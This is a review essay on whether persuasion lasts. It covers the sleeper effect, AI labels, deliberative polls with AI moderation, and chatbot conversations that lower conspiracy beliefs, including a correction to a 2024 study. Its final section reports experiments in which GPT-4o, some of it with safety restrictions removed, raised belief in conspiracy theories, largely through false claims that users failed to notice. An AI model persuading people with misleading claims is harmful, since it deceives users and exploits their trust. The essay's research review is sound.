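The link between a weak start and a strong rise is partly a statistical artefact, because a group that scores low at first by chance will tend to score higher next time. Kumkale and Albarracín found the same link across 26 data sets and concede that it is "perhaps a statistical necessity".

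Pratkanis and colleagues then looked for a procedure that would produce the effect every time. In 16 experiments, 478 people read a series of short messages on a computer, about consumer products or policies such as free school textbooks, and gave their opinions at varying points in a single session of an hour or less. Five of the 26 tests showed a significant sleeper effect, when chance alone should have produced fewer than one. In four of those five, the discounting cue came after the message. But the researchers tried to repeat three of the successful experiments and failed each time. In a later experiment, the effect was of borderline significance until they removed the data for three unpersuasive messages.

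A seventeenth experiment reused the argument about the four-day week, with a follow-up after six weeks. When the warning came after the argument, agreement rose by 0.30 standard deviations, which was only just significant. It rose by 0.23 with a shortened version of the argument, and fell by 0.08 when the warning came first. Because this experiment varied the order directly, it is better evidence that order matters than a comparison of different studies.

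Two years earlier, the same four researchers had criticised this kind of search in *Under What Conditions Does Theory Obstruct Research Progress?* (Greenwald, Leippe and colleagues, 1986). The paper uses the 40-year history of the sleeper effect as an example of confirmation bias, in which researchers keep revising a procedure until it gives the result their theory predicts. Such a search can discover real conditions for an effect, but it provides little evidence of how often those conditions occur outside experiments.

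### The size of the effect

Kumkale and Albarracín combined 72 data sets from 24 reports in a meta-analysis, with follow-ups an average of 18 days after the message. Agreement with distrusted messages rose by 0.08 standard deviations, but it rose just as much among people who had read nothing. Agreement with messages from trusted sources fell by 0.21. On average, the sleeper effect therefore appeared only relative to messages from trusted sources.

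The average may hide a small absolute effect. People who had read a distrusted message agreed with it more than people who had read nothing, by 0.19 standard deviations right afterwards and 0.30 later. The intervals around these figures overlap, and the figures come from partly different sets of experiments. Most experiments were also too small to settle the matter on their own, since a typical one gave the discounting cue to about 27 participants.

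An absolute effect of about 0.25 standard deviations appeared when the cue came after the message and people had good reason or opportunity to think about the arguments, for example because the topic affected them personally or they had read the message more than once. In other combinations, the average rise was at most 0.11 standard deviations. But the larger estimate depends heavily on one procedure. Of the eleven data sets from experiments that repeated the message and gave the cue last, seven came from Gruder and colleagues and two from the repeat of their work by Pratkanis and colleagues. The analysis excluded as an outlier a twelfth data set, in which agreement had fallen by more than one standard deviation.

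Agreement also rose more when the cue was a disclaimer, a note saying that the message was wrong, than when it was an untrustworthy source (0.22 versus 0.02). Part of this difference was due to order, because the disclaimers always came last. When the untrustworthy source also came last, the rise was 0.09, with an interval that included zero.

Thinking carefully about the arguments seems to strengthen the sleeper effect. In an experiment by Mazursky and Schul (1988), people read a message about a new car and then learned that they should not trust it. Those told to imagine driving the car and write down their thoughts about the arguments became 0.59 standard deviations more persuaded over time, while those not given these instructions became slightly less persuaded. A view that strengthens in this way may therefore have real reasons behind it, even though the person no longer has in mind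 her reason for doubting them.

In the 11 data sets that measured memory for the cue, the rise was smaller where more people remembered it at the follow-up. In the second experiment by Gruder and colleagues, no more than 6% of any group could recall the warning six weeks later.

### Whether an AI label makes people discount a message

A person who discounts an argument because an AI made it could later remember the argument but forget its source. Suppose a woman gives the manager who promoted his relative an immorality rating of 8, and a chatbot then argues that the promotion harmed nobody. She knows that chatbots make things up, so she stays at 8. Six weeks later she remembers the argument without recalling that it came from a chatbot, and she answers 6. The chatbot's influence would have grown during the weeks she was away from it, and a study that measured only her immediate reaction would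 have found no effect.

Whether this is a loss depends on what she has forgotten. If the chatbot argued that no better candidate wanted the job, and that fact is in the scenario, she can check it herself, so it doesn't matter who pointed it out. If the chatbot claimed that relatives usually perform well after a promotion, she had only its word for that. Her distrust was then a sensible response to weak evidence, and she now accepts the claim without any new reason.

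A sleeper effect can occur here only if knowing that the source is an AI makes its message less persuasive at first. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) tested this with 1,601 Americans, who read an AI-generated message about a public policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and gave the rest no label. Of those who saw a label, 94.6% believed it, but the labels had no significant effect on how much the message changed people's attitudes, how accurate they thought it was, or whether they intended to share it.

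The study could have missed a small reduction in the message's influence, but an absolute sleeper effect needs a cue that cancels most of that influence. A study with this many participants would be unlikely to miss a reduction that large. The label described the AI as an expert, though, so it may not have raised the doubts that people have about an ordinary chatbot.

Conversations gave a similar result. Dolan (2025), in *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies*, reports an experiment by Esther Boissin and colleagues. In it, 955 people discussed a conspiracy theory or another doubtful belief with GPT-4o, which argued against it. The researchers told some participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to an "expert". Belief in conspiracy theories fell by about 12 points out of 100, and other doubtful beliefs by about 6, whichever description people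 had heard.

The word "expert" only partly concealed that the partner was an AI. When the researchers asked later, 45% of the people told they were talking to an "expert" described their partner as human, and 21% mentioned that it might have been an AI. The reductions were similar among those who believed they had talked to a person, although this belief was not randomly assigned. Boissin cautions that source effects may still matter elsewhere. Her team plans to present the AI as an adversary or a source of low trust, which would be closer to what a sleeper effect requires.

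People can also think less of a message because an AI wrote it and still be persuaded by it, so studies of how people evaluate messages do not settle the question. In *The effect of source disclosure on evaluation of AI-generated messages* (2023), 142 young adults rated and ranked warnings about vaping, half AI-generated and half tweets. About half the participants saw labels giving the true source. Someone might rank an AI's warning last because of its label and still be put off vaping as much as they would have been without the label.

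Even when people distrust AI, a conversation with an AI adviser is unlikely to produce the sleeper effect. The user usually knows from the start that she is talking to an AI, and in the earlier experiments agreement did not rise over time when people learned about an untrustworthy source before reading the message. An AI label also identifies a source, whereas the clearest effects came from notes saying that the message was false. The effect is more likely when someone reads a convincing article and only afterwards learns that an AI wrote it and that it contains errors.

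Warnings on false headlines are a closer parallel to that case. In *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted*, Grady, Ditto and Loftus (2021) treated these warnings as discounting cues and found that they helped only briefly. Belief in the headlines rose again within two weeks, though by less when the warning came before the headline. But people may forget a warning that a claim is false more easily than they forget a long exchange with a chatbot.

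A limited search found no experiment that directly tested for a sleeper effect with an AI as the distrusted source, and the available follow-ups of AI persuasion don't settle whether one occurs. The average effect that Hackenburg and colleagues measured shrank over five to ten months, but an average can fall even if a minority who distrusted the AI moved towards its position. The effect in the study of moral judgements looked larger after two weeks, but this isn't an example of a sleeper effect because the chatbot had changed people's ratings immediately.

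People who trust AI could experience a different kind of sleeper effect. *How people can become persuaded by weak messages presented by credible communicators* (Albarracin, Kumkale and Vento, 2017) describes cases in which a weak argument from a credible source becomes more persuasive with time. It attributes this to people paying more attention to the source than to the arguments. Someone might notice that a trusted adviser's argument is poor and keep her own view, then later remember only that a knowledgeable adviser recommended the opposite. If she then changed her mind, she would be deferring to the adviser after forgetting the flaw she had found.

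## Follow-ups of organised deliberation, with and without AI

Deliberative polls come close to testing whether careful thought makes a new view last, because participants spend a weekend hearing arguments on both sides, questioning experts and talking with people who disagree with them. At one such event in 2019, American voters changed their minds on many policies, but most of the change had gone ten months later. Even so, a year after the event they planned to vote quite differently from a control group.

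### How a deliberative poll works

The political scientist James Fishkin pioneered deliberative polling to find out what the public would think about an issue if it had the time and information to consider it properly. Organisers survey a random sample of the public, then bring these people together, usually for a long weekend. An advisory committee with differing views checks the briefing materials for balance and accuracy. Participants discuss the arguments for and against each proposal in small moderated groups, and each group agrees on questions for a panel of experts who disagree with one another. At the end, participants answer the original survey again. Where possible, a control group answers the same surveys without the briefing or discussions.

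In *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021) call the final answers considered judgments because participants give them after weighing competing arguments. To limit social pressure, moderators don't share their views, groups don't have to reach a consensus, and nobody votes by a show of hands. Participants give their final opinions only in a confidential questionnaire.

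The term "considered judgment" describes the conditions under which people answered, and doesn't guarantee that each of them deliberated. A participant could attend every session and then simply adopt the opinion of the most impressive expert, and her answer would still count as a considered judgment.

### America in One Room

In September 2019, 526 registered US voters met at a hotel in Dallas for an event called America in One Room. NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, recruited them from a nationally representative panel, along with a control group of 844. From Thursday afternoon to Sunday lunchtime, participants discussed 47 proposals on immigration, the economy, the environment, health care and foreign policy. All but three participants stayed to the end and completed the final survey.

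The researchers concentrated on the 26 proposals that divided Democrats and Republicans most sharply. On each, at least 15% of Democrats had chosen one end of the scale and at least 15% of Republicans the other. After the weekend, the average positions of the two parties were significantly closer on 20 of the 26. Republican support for reducing the number of refugees, for example, fell from 65% to 34%. Republican support for DACA, a programme that protects people brought to the country illegally as children, rose from 36% to 61%. The control group's positions hardly changed.

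The parties could move closer together even when one moved away from the centre. Democrats' opposition to reducing the number of refugees rose from 58% to 75%. The gap between the parties still narrowed, from 3.75 points to 2.33 on a scale from 0 to 10, because Republicans moved further in the same direction.

In *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024) surveyed both groups again in July 2020, in October and after the presidential election in November, but repeated the policy questions only in July. They averaged each person's answers to the 26 divisive questions into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). The table gives participants' average scores, and its last column divides the change that remained in July by the change right after the weekend. These changes are the ones reported in the article, which differ slightly from the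 gaps between the averages because some people missed a survey.

| Issue area | Before | Right after | Ten months later | Share of change left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 4.34 | 3.17 | 4.01 | 29% |
| Foreign policy | 3.87 | 2.87 | 3.71 | 16% |
| Economy | 4.26 | 4.79 | 4.34 | 13% |
| Health care | 4.03 | 3.79 | 3.81 | 96% |
| Environment | 4.04 | 3.91 | 4.12 | None |
| All five areas | 4.14 | 3.87 | 4.05 | 33% |

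These shares ignore the control group, so they are not retention ratios. When the researchers compared changes in the two groups' opinions over the ten months, the effect on policy opinions appeared to "wash out". The 96% for health care could therefore reflect something that happened to everyone, such as the pandemic. *The Lasting Effects of Deliberation on Civic Engagement*, a summary from the Stanford research centre CDDRL, describes the remaining policy change as significant compared with the control group, but the article it summarises does not support this.

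The averages also understate how much individuals changed their views. In the middle of the scale, people who leaned conservative moved left over the weekend and people who leaned liberal moved right, which partly cancelled out. These individual changes had largely reversed by July too, as had the improvement in how Democrats and Republicans felt about each other.

### What lasted in voting and engagement

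In October 2020, 59.5% of participants intended to vote for Joe Biden and 31.3% for Donald Trump, a gap of 28 points, compared with 4 points in the control group. Participants were also more likely to say they would vote (91%, against 86% of the control group). The article gives no comparable vote intentions from the end of the weekend, so we can't calculate what share of any immediate effect lasted.

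The 28-point gap overstates the weekend's effect because the groups already differed. Participants' initial policy scores were 0.33 points more liberal than the control group's, which is more than the 0.27 points they moved on average during the event. The control group also had a higher share of Republicans, by 5 percentage points, and fewer university graduates. The researchers show that these differences stayed about the same from survey to survey, which is good evidence that dropout did not create the gap in voting but doesn't correct for the differences at the start.

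A further analysis partly addresses this problem. The researchers used the control group to build a model that predicted people's votes from their initial policy scores, party, opinions of the candidates and other characteristics, then applied it to the participants. The predictions were accurate for most participants, but those who had started with scores between 3 and 5 favoured Biden more than the model predicted. Something seems to have changed in this group that their initial characteristics do not explain.

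Fishkin and colleagues attribute the change to a "civic awakening". They treat it as a latent variable, meaning something that researchers cannot measure directly and have to infer from other measurements. They used four indicators:

- how far a person's policy score moved during the weekend, as a sign of involvement in the discussions
- how closely the person followed the election campaign
- whether the person felt that their political opinions were worth listening to
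- whether the person knew which party controlled each house of Congress

In the follow-up surveys, participants scored higher than the control group on the last three. Their knowledge of who controlled Congress had not risen right after the weekend but was higher ten months later. They had presumably learned this on their own, since the event did not cover it.

The researchers used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step, to connect these indicators with voting. For example, if taking part made people 10 percentage points more likely to follow the campaign closely, and following it closely made them 20 points more likely to vote, this route would raise turnout by 2 points (10% of 20).

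How closely participants followed the campaign, how much they valued their own opinions and how much they knew about politics all helped to explain why they were more likely to intend to vote. Only the change in their policy scores during the weekend explained the intention to vote for Biden. It raised the probability of voting for him by about 2 percentage points, or about 6 among people who had started with scores between 3 and 5. Biden's share of vote intentions was 15 points higher among participants than in the control group, so most of that difference must have had other causes, including the groups' different starting points.

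Mediation analysis also assumes that nothing unmeasured affects both the intermediate step and the vote. If a participant's sister became a campaign volunteer, for example, he might follow the news more closely and be more likely to vote, without one causing the other. The results were much the same when the researchers used official voting records, so they do not depend on people falsely claiming to have voted.

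Votes differed even though policy opinions had mostly returned to where they started. The researchers suggest that deliberation made people better at connecting their votes with their policy views, and policy scores did predict votes more strongly among participants than in the control group. But this difference was larger for the scores from July 2020 than for those from the end of the weekend, so participants' votes seem to have followed their later opinions more closely than their considered judgments. Deliberation may have left them more interested in politics without preserving the conclusions they had reached.

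### Later polls

A later poll in the same series dealt with democratic reform. Helena's *America in One Room* follow-up, a draft report by the organisation behind the project, covers more than 500 people who deliberated online and answered the questions again about three months later. Some of its results, with shares calculated in the same way as before:

| Position | Before | Right after | Three months later | Share of change left |
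|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restore voting rights to people with felony convictions when they leave prison | 50% | 65% | 58% | 53% |
| Oppose letting parties challenge voters' eligibility at polling places | 49% | 72% | 59% | 43% |
| Use ranked-choice voting in congressional primaries | 44% | 53% | 49% | 56% |
| Make sure everyone who wants to vote can do so | 75% | 92% | 85% | 59% |
| Audit a random sample of ballots in each election | 57% | 64% | 64% | 100% |

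These shares are higher than most of those from 2019, but the follow-up came much sooner, and the draft includes only policy changes that still differed significantly from the control group after three months. Leaving out the changes that disappeared makes opinion changes look more durable than they were. Suppose deliberation shifts opinion by 10 points on each of 20 proposals, and later 5 of these shifts shrink to 6 points while the other 15 vanish. A report covering only those 5 would show 60% retention, but the average across all 20 would be 15%.

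As in 2019, engagement seems to have lasted better than most policy opinions. The share of participants who felt they had political opinions worth listening to rose from 65% to 75% and was still 74% three months later.

In this poll, AI moderated the discussions but did not advise the participants. The groups met by video on a Stanford platform that gives each speaker up to 45 seconds, encourages quiet members to contribute, intervenes when someone is uncivil and moves the group through the agenda. The group decides whether it has discussed a proposal enough. The software influences who speaks and when, but the arguments come from the briefing materials, the experts and the participants.

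Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, in *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy*, used the same platform for a 2021 poll on climate and energy, with 962 participants and a control group of 661. Participants' answers changed significantly on 66 of 72 questions. The researchers also looked for signs of the reasons behind these changes. People who came to agree more with factual statements about climate change also moved further towards supporting climate action, and this link was stronger among participants than in the control group. The link comes closer to showing people's reasons than policy ratings alone. But people may adjust their factual beliefs to suit a policy they have come to like, and the researchers didn't ask them to explain how the facts supported it.

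In October 2022, a year after the climate poll, the researchers asked participants and the control group which party should control Congress. After adjusting for party and other characteristics, the control group's answers had little to do with how important they considered climate change for their vote. Among participants, those who considered it more important were more likely to favour the Democrats. There was no such difference between the groups for crime or democracy, which participants had not discussed. This suggests that participants still connected climate change with their political choices a year later. However, the comparison isn't fully experimental, because the researchers asked about the importance of climate change after the deliberation, which could have changed participants' answers.

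The evidence on first-time voters is thinner. Helena reports that 430 students who were about to start their last year of high school or had just finished it met in Washington in July 2024. Siu reports in *The Long-Term Effects of Deliberation Among First-Time Voters* that surveys before and after that year's election found "some persistent opinion changes" and greater confidence in discussing policy. The conference abstract gives no figures, so the size of the lasting changes is unclear.

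### What a return to earlier views can mean

Even a complete return to earlier opinions could have several explanations. Suppose a Republican participant gives the proposal to reduce the number of refugees a 7 before the weekend, a 5 afterwards and a 7 again the following July.

He may have forgotten the information that changed his mind, such as an expert's answer about how officials screen refugees. If so, reminding him should move him back towards 5. Or he may remember it well but have spent months hearing his friends and his party's candidates argue for taking fewer refugees. A reminder would then have little effect, though his rating might drop again once the campaign was over.

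The 5 may also never have been his settled view. After three friendly days in a group that included supporters of refugees, he may have given a lower number out of goodwill, even on a confidential form. He would then probably have gone back to 7 within days of returning home. The first follow-up came ten months after the event, too late to show whether he went back quickly or slowly.

Fishkin and colleagues mention fading memories, the return to familiar social networks and media, and new events in the news. Their surveys don't show how much each contributed. New events might have given some participants a good reason to change their minds again, which would be further deliberation rather than decay.

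The researchers argue that a deliberative poll is still sound advice to policymakers if participants later return to their earlier opinions, because its purpose is to learn what people think while the arguments are fresh. This is convincing if participants forgot the arguments or came under pressure from their party. But if they never firmly held their new opinions, the advice was already unreliable when they gave it.

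Voluntary attendance also makes both lasting and lost changes hard to interpret, because people willing to spend a weekend discussing politics with strangers may be unusually open to changing their minds. NORC's random sampling doesn't solve this, since people could turn down the invitation. Dropout was a smaller problem in 2019. A year after the event, 463 of the 523 participants who had completed it and 710 of the 844 people in the control group answered the survey.

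The treatment also combined briefing materials, experts, moderated discussion and several days with political opponents. Fishkin and colleagues cite experiments in which people who received only the information changed their opinions little or not at all. This suggests that discussion matters, but it does not show whether people learned from each other's reasons or just came to like each other.

A control group removes the effect of news only if both groups respond to it in the same way. Participants in the 2019 event followed the presidential campaign more closely afterwards, so their later opinions may partly reflect what they read then. All of these polls took place in the United States, and the campaign that followed the 2019 event was especially bitter. Opinions might last longer in a country with less partisan conflict, or on an issue that the parties ignore.

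### Deliberation through an AI mediator

In the American polls, AI at most managed the discussion. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) gave it a larger role. Their system, the Habermas Machine, writes statements that a group can jointly endorse. They named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions will reach agreement.

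The experiments involved 5,734 people in Britain, usually in groups of five. Each person first wrote a short private opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model then drafted possible group statements, and another predicted how each member would rank them. The system combined the predicted rankings as if they were votes. Members rated and ranked the resulting statements, then wrote criticisms of the winner. The system used the criticisms to write new versions, which members then ranked. Each question took about 15 minutes.

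The first of the researchers' two measures was how much people liked the statements. In 75 groups, one randomly chosen member was trained to act as mediator and promised a bonus for writing the preferred statement. The others preferred the AI's statement 56% of the time. They also endorsed it more strongly, even after the researchers adjusted for its greater length. But people can endorse a statement as a fair compromise without changing their own opinion.

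The second measure was people's own positions on the questions, which they gave in surveys immediately before and after the session. Group agreement was the gap between the percentages who agreed and disagreed with a position. It rose after the AI mediated, but not after people exchanged opinions without a mediator. The same result appeared in a virtual citizens' assembly with a demographically representative sample.

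Small changes of mind can have a large effect on this index. In a group of five that splits three to two, agreement is 20 points. If one person in the minority moves from "somewhat disagree" to "somewhat agree", the split becomes four to one and agreement rises to 60. She could easily move back within a week. She may have changed her answer because the group statement gave her a good reason she had not considered, or only because she learned from it that most of the others disagreed with her.

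A later survey without the AI would help to show whether such changes last, but the experiments do not appear to have included one. The published procedure describes surveys only immediately before and after the session. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) reviews the findings and reports that groups were less divided afterwards, but mentions no later follow-up.

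Some critics doubt that agreement is the right goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes Volpe's objection that a system built to maximise consensus may conflict with participants' freedom to work out their views by talking to one another. Maximising consensus may also produce agreement that doesn't last. The Habermas Machine selects statements by predicting which ones people will endorse, and people can broadly endorse a statement because it leaves out their hardest disagreement. Those who agreed on the vague version might divide again when they had to decide the details.

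More recent work uses AI at other stages of deliberation. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), some participants worked through an issue with an AI before discussing it in a group. They changed their opinions more than the control group did before the discussion, but no more over the whole experiment. During the discussion, the gap between the most extreme opinions in their groups narrowed more than in the other conditions.

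According to the paper, the similar overall change suggests that the AI did not systematically steer people. This is somewhat reassuring, but people's opinions can change by similar amounts even if they don't understand the issue equally well. The last opinion survey in this comparison came after the group discussion, so it does not show how well the views lasted.

*Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026) had groups of three decide how to allocate money to charities, and asked members after each round how satisfied they were and whether they felt heard. Average satisfaction was 4.5 without an AI facilitator and with each of two kinds of AI facilitation. Such ratings can help designers improve a discussion, but they are weak evidence of whether people will stand by its outcome.

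*Habermolt* (2026) goes furthest by proposing that AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf. It points out that even with an efficient AI mediator, participants have to read, write and return as the discussion develops, which limits how many can take part. Delegation would remove much of this effort, but participants also learn the arguments through it. Someone who adopted the result without reading the discussion would have to trust her representative that it was sound.

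## Factual beliefs after a conversation with AI

The best-known evidence that a change of view can outlast a conversation with an AI adviser concerns conspiracy theories. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, *Science*, September 2024) reported that people still believed less in a conspiracy theory two months after discussing it with an AI for about eight minutes. The researchers have since had to correct their data, and other studies have found effects that were smaller or faded more. Some of these experiments also removed or replaced parts of the conversation, which gives some idea of what people take away from it.

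### The 2024 conspiracy study

The paper reports two main experiments with American adults, and only the first had follow-ups. For that one, the researchers asked 1,055 people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed in and the evidence that had convinced them. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo condensed each answer into a statement, which participants rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). About 72% of the participants believed in a conspiracy theory and went on to the experiment.

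The researchers randomly assigned 60% of these believers to discuss their theory with the AI for three rounds. The AI had access to their reasons and rating in advance and had instructions to change their minds. If someone thought the flag's apparent waving showed that NASA had faked the moon landings, the AI might reply that a rod along the top edge held the flag out. The other 40% had a conversation in the same format about a neutral topic, such as whether cats or dogs make better companions. The researchers told everyone they were talking to an AI.

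Right after the conversation, belief had fallen by 16.8 points more in the treated group than in the control group (interval 13.8 to 19.7). In the treated group, 27% now rated their theory below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2% in the control group. Most treated participants therefore did not reject their theory, even if they had become less sure of it.

The researchers asked participants to rate the same statement again 10 days and two months later. Compared with the ratings right after the conversation, average belief had changed by 0.6 points after 10 days and 0.03 points after two months. Neither change was significant, and the interval around the second runs from −2.2 to 2.3 points. If a fifth of the effect had disappeared, belief would have risen by more than 3 points, which the study would probably have detected.

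In the paper's study, 14% of participants did not complete the follow-up. When the researchers assumed that all of them had returned to their original belief, the effect was still 12.7 points, about three-quarters of the immediate effect. This is a demanding test, because few of the missing participants are likely to have gone all the way back.

In the second experiment, the AI reduced belief by 12.3 points more than the control conversation did. The researchers had dropped an opening questionnaire about popular conspiracy theories, which might have suggested theories to participants, and had blocked pasting so that participants could not easily have a chatbot write their answers. They did not follow up with these participants, so all the evidence that the effect lasts comes from the experiment with the larger immediate effect. Costello said that more experiments would have to replicate the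 finding that the effect lasts, according to Axios' *Chatbots can chip away at belief in conspiracy theories* (2024).

### The correction to the 2024 study

In June 2026, *Science* published an expression of concern about the paper. Such a notice warns readers of possible problems while the journal investigates. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, a news release from the journal's publisher, describes two faults. The analysis had not applied the criteria for screening participants as the paper described, and an error in merging code had added extra rows to the public dataset. The researchers had sent the journal a corrected analysis and reported that its results matched the originals in direction, statistical significance and substantive size.

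That was the researchers' own assessment, which *Science* was still evaluating. The immediate effect has some independent support. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the results in two experiments at Dartmouth College (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*). The article doesn't mention whether they followed up with participants.

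On 29 September 2026, the researchers added corrected data to the paper's 2024 public archive, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. The corrected samples contain 748 people in the first experiment and 1,346 in the second, a total of 2,094, compared with 2,190 in the paper's abstract. The first experiment, which had the follow-ups, had a small net loss, from about 760 people (72% of the original 1,055 participants) to 748.

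The archive's new summary still says that the conversations reduced belief by about 20% and that the effect remained after two months. But it gives no corrected figures for persistence, and as of early October 2026 *Science* does not appear to have published the correction. All the results above, including the 16.8 points and the changes at 10 days and two months, are therefore the uncorrected 2024 figures.

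The dropout rate also needs clarifying. In a later paper, *Just the Facts* (2026), Costello, Pennycook and Rand say that about 78% of both the treated and control groups completed the first follow-up, which implies dropout of about 22%, not the 14% they reported in 2024. The similar return rates are reassuring, but if the original check covered too few of the missing people, its estimate of 12.7 points may be somewhat too high.

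### Misconceptions about psychology

Comparing an AI conversation with small talk shows whether it changes beliefs, but not whether it does so better than reading. Corbett and Tangen (2025), in the preprint *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths*, made both comparisons using misconceptions about psychology, such as the claim that we use only 10% of our brains. Their 375 participants rated 16 misconceptions from 0 to 100 and explained why they believed the one they had rated highest. Some then discussed it for three rounds with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Anthropic's AI model. Others read a textbook-style passage of similar length about it, and a control group talked with the AI about a neutral topic.

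The table shows how many points average belief in the misconception had fallen since the first survey, among people who completed every follow-up.

| Group | Right after | 10 days later | Two months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discussed the misconception with AI | 38.9 | 40.9 | 34.1 |
| Read the textbook passage | 30.5 | 29.0 | 26.3 |
| Control conversation | 3.7 | 11.5 | 13.7 |

The AI conversation initially reduced belief in the misconception by 35.1 points relative to the control group. After two months the difference was 20.3 points, a retention ratio of 58%, compared with 47% for the textbook passage. Only about 5 points of the roughly 15-point drop in the effect came from participants in the AI group returning to the misconception. The other 10 came from the control group, whose belief kept falling without any correction from the researchers.

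Part of this drop may be due to chance, because the highest of each participant's 16 ratings was probably a little too high and would tend to fall once the participant had forgotten it. Some people in the control group may also have looked the claim up. Ratings in the treated group would have drifted down in the same way, hiding some of that group's return to the misconception.

The 2024 conspiracy study describes its test of durability as a model with terms for group and time of measurement. Such a model shows whether belief changed after the conversation, but not necessarily whether the gap between the groups narrowed. If the control group's belief drifted down over the two months, the effect would have shrunk even if the treated group's ratings held steady. The check on dropouts is more informative because it seems to compare the groups directly, and it suggests that most of the gap remained.

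Corbett and Tangen conclude that the effects of the AI conversation and the textbook converged over time. After adjusting for starting beliefs, they found that the AI had lowered belief by 9.8 points more than the textbook at first, 12.2 points more after 10 days and 8.1 points more after two months. Only the two-month difference was not statistically reliable. But 8.1 is not much less than 9.8, and the interval around it runs from a 17.3-point lead for the AI to a 1.1-point lead for the textbook. The study is therefore weak evidence that the AI's advantage faded, and whether it lasted remains uncertain.

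Dropout adds to the uncertainty. After two months, 20% of the control group was missing, compared with 11% of the AI group and 8% of the textbook group. Those who left had started with similar beliefs to those who stayed, but they may have responded differently.

The AI conversation also had no detectable effect on the misconceptions participants did not discuss. In the 2024 study, by contrast, belief in 15 other conspiracy theories fell by about 3 points. Corbett and Tangen suggest that people may hold conspiracy theories as parts of a connected worldview and psychological myths as separate errors. For example, someone who learns that brain scans show activity throughout the brain has no reason to doubt that body language reveals lying.

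### Conspiracy theories about unfolding events

Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked about the same theory each time, so a participant could have kept rating it lower without applying anything she had learned. In their 2026 study, Costello, Rabb and colleagues came closer to testing whether people apply what they learn by having them discuss a recent shooting with an AI and later asking them about a different event.

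In the experiment on the killing of Charlie Kirk, the conversation with the AI lowered participants' belief in their own theory by 7.5 points compared with an unrelated chat. In the later survey about the church shooting in Michigan, participants who had had that conversation were no less conspiratorial than the others, although the carry-over estimated from the persistence coefficient was 12%.

These results are less contradictory than they seem. If 12% of a 7.5-point effect carried over, the groups should have differed by about 0.9 points. The interval around the estimated difference includes both 0.9 points and zero. The follow-up had 872 people. Judging by the width of that interval, it would have needed around 18,000 to detect 0.9 points reliably. The persistence coefficient also includes changes of mind that the AI did not cause, so the conversation may not account for all of the 12%.

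The earlier experiment in the same study, run about a week after the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024, found a clearer carry-over. In a survey two months later, after a gunman was found on Trump's property, people who had discussed the first attempt with the AI had about half the others' odds of saying that the truth about the new incident would stay hidden from most people. However, only 270 of the original believers answered this survey, and the researchers had not registered the study in advance.

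What the AI said may partly explain the difference. Almost nothing was known about the motives of the gunman in the first attempt on Trump, so the AI relied less on facts and more on advice to be cautious while information was scarce and to look for credible sources. That advice applies to any breaking news. In the Kirk experiment the AI had more facts to use, but facts about Kirk's killer don't help people judge a church shooting in Michigan. The difference could also arise because the second attempt on Trump resembled the first much more closely than the church shooting resembled the Kirk case.

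### Which part of the conversation does the work

*Just the Facts* looked for the active ingredient by changing one feature of the original conversation at a time. Its first experiment had 1,290 participants and used GPT-4. These are some of the results:

| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief |
|---|---|
| Original | 10.9 |
| AI has instructions to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| AI keeps its replies short | 13.8 |
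| Participants know that the AI will try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Participants expect a debate | 11.9 |
| AI avoids evidence and reasoned argument | 3.8 |

Only the last version was clearly less effective. In it, the AI still said that the theory was false, but it used stories, analogies and appeals to emotion. For example, it asked participants to think about the victims of the 9/11 attacks. The experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 6 or 7 points, more than half of the original effect, so some of the other features may have smaller effects.

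Another version addressed a problem with how the researchers measured belief. The statement participants rated often included their own evidence. Someone who learned that a rod held the flag out might lower her rating of "NASA faked the moon landings, as the waving flag shows" and still think that NASA had faked them. When the researchers left such evidence out of the statement, belief still fell by 13.3 points, so the effect was not limited to doubts about the evidence.

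The second experiment, with 903 participants and the newer GPT-5.2, tested whether lowering belief requires a conversation. Some participants instead received a single message from the AI that addressed the theory and reasons they had described. This lowered belief by 10.3 points more than an unrelated chat did, compared with 13.1 for the full conversation. The single message had an estimated 79% of the conversation's effect (interval 58% to 101%).

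Facts seem to need some connection to a person's belief to change it. In the experiments on unfolding events, some participants read a list of 15 verified facts about the shooting. The AI conversation lowered belief by about 6 points more than the list did, so the list lowered it by only about 1 point. The textbook passages on psychology had almost three-quarters of the AI's immediate effect. They were not personalised either, but each explained the evidence on the reader's misconception, while a list of facts leaves readers to work out what the facts imply.

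These comparisons concern immediate changes, and *Just the Facts* describes no later survey of its participants. The effects of a single message might fade faster than those of a conversation in which people type replies and objections, as Greenwald's account of memory for one's own thoughts would predict. In the textbook study, reading retained a somewhat smaller share of its effect than conversation did, but the estimates are imprecise, so this is only a hint.

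### AI that argues for conspiracy theories

If evidence changes minds, it matters whether people can tell good evidence from bad. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments in which GPT-4o argued for or against a conspiracy theory with 2,724 Americans who were unsure about it. A version with its safety restrictions removed was as effective at raising belief as at lowering it, and the standard version had very similar effects.

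Participants rated the AI more positively, and their trust in AI increased more, when it argued for the theory than when it argued against it. Their impression of the conversation was therefore a poor guide to whether it had misled them. GPT-4o raised belief much less when instructed to use only accurate information, which suggests that much of its influence had come from false or misleading claims that participants did not recognise as such.

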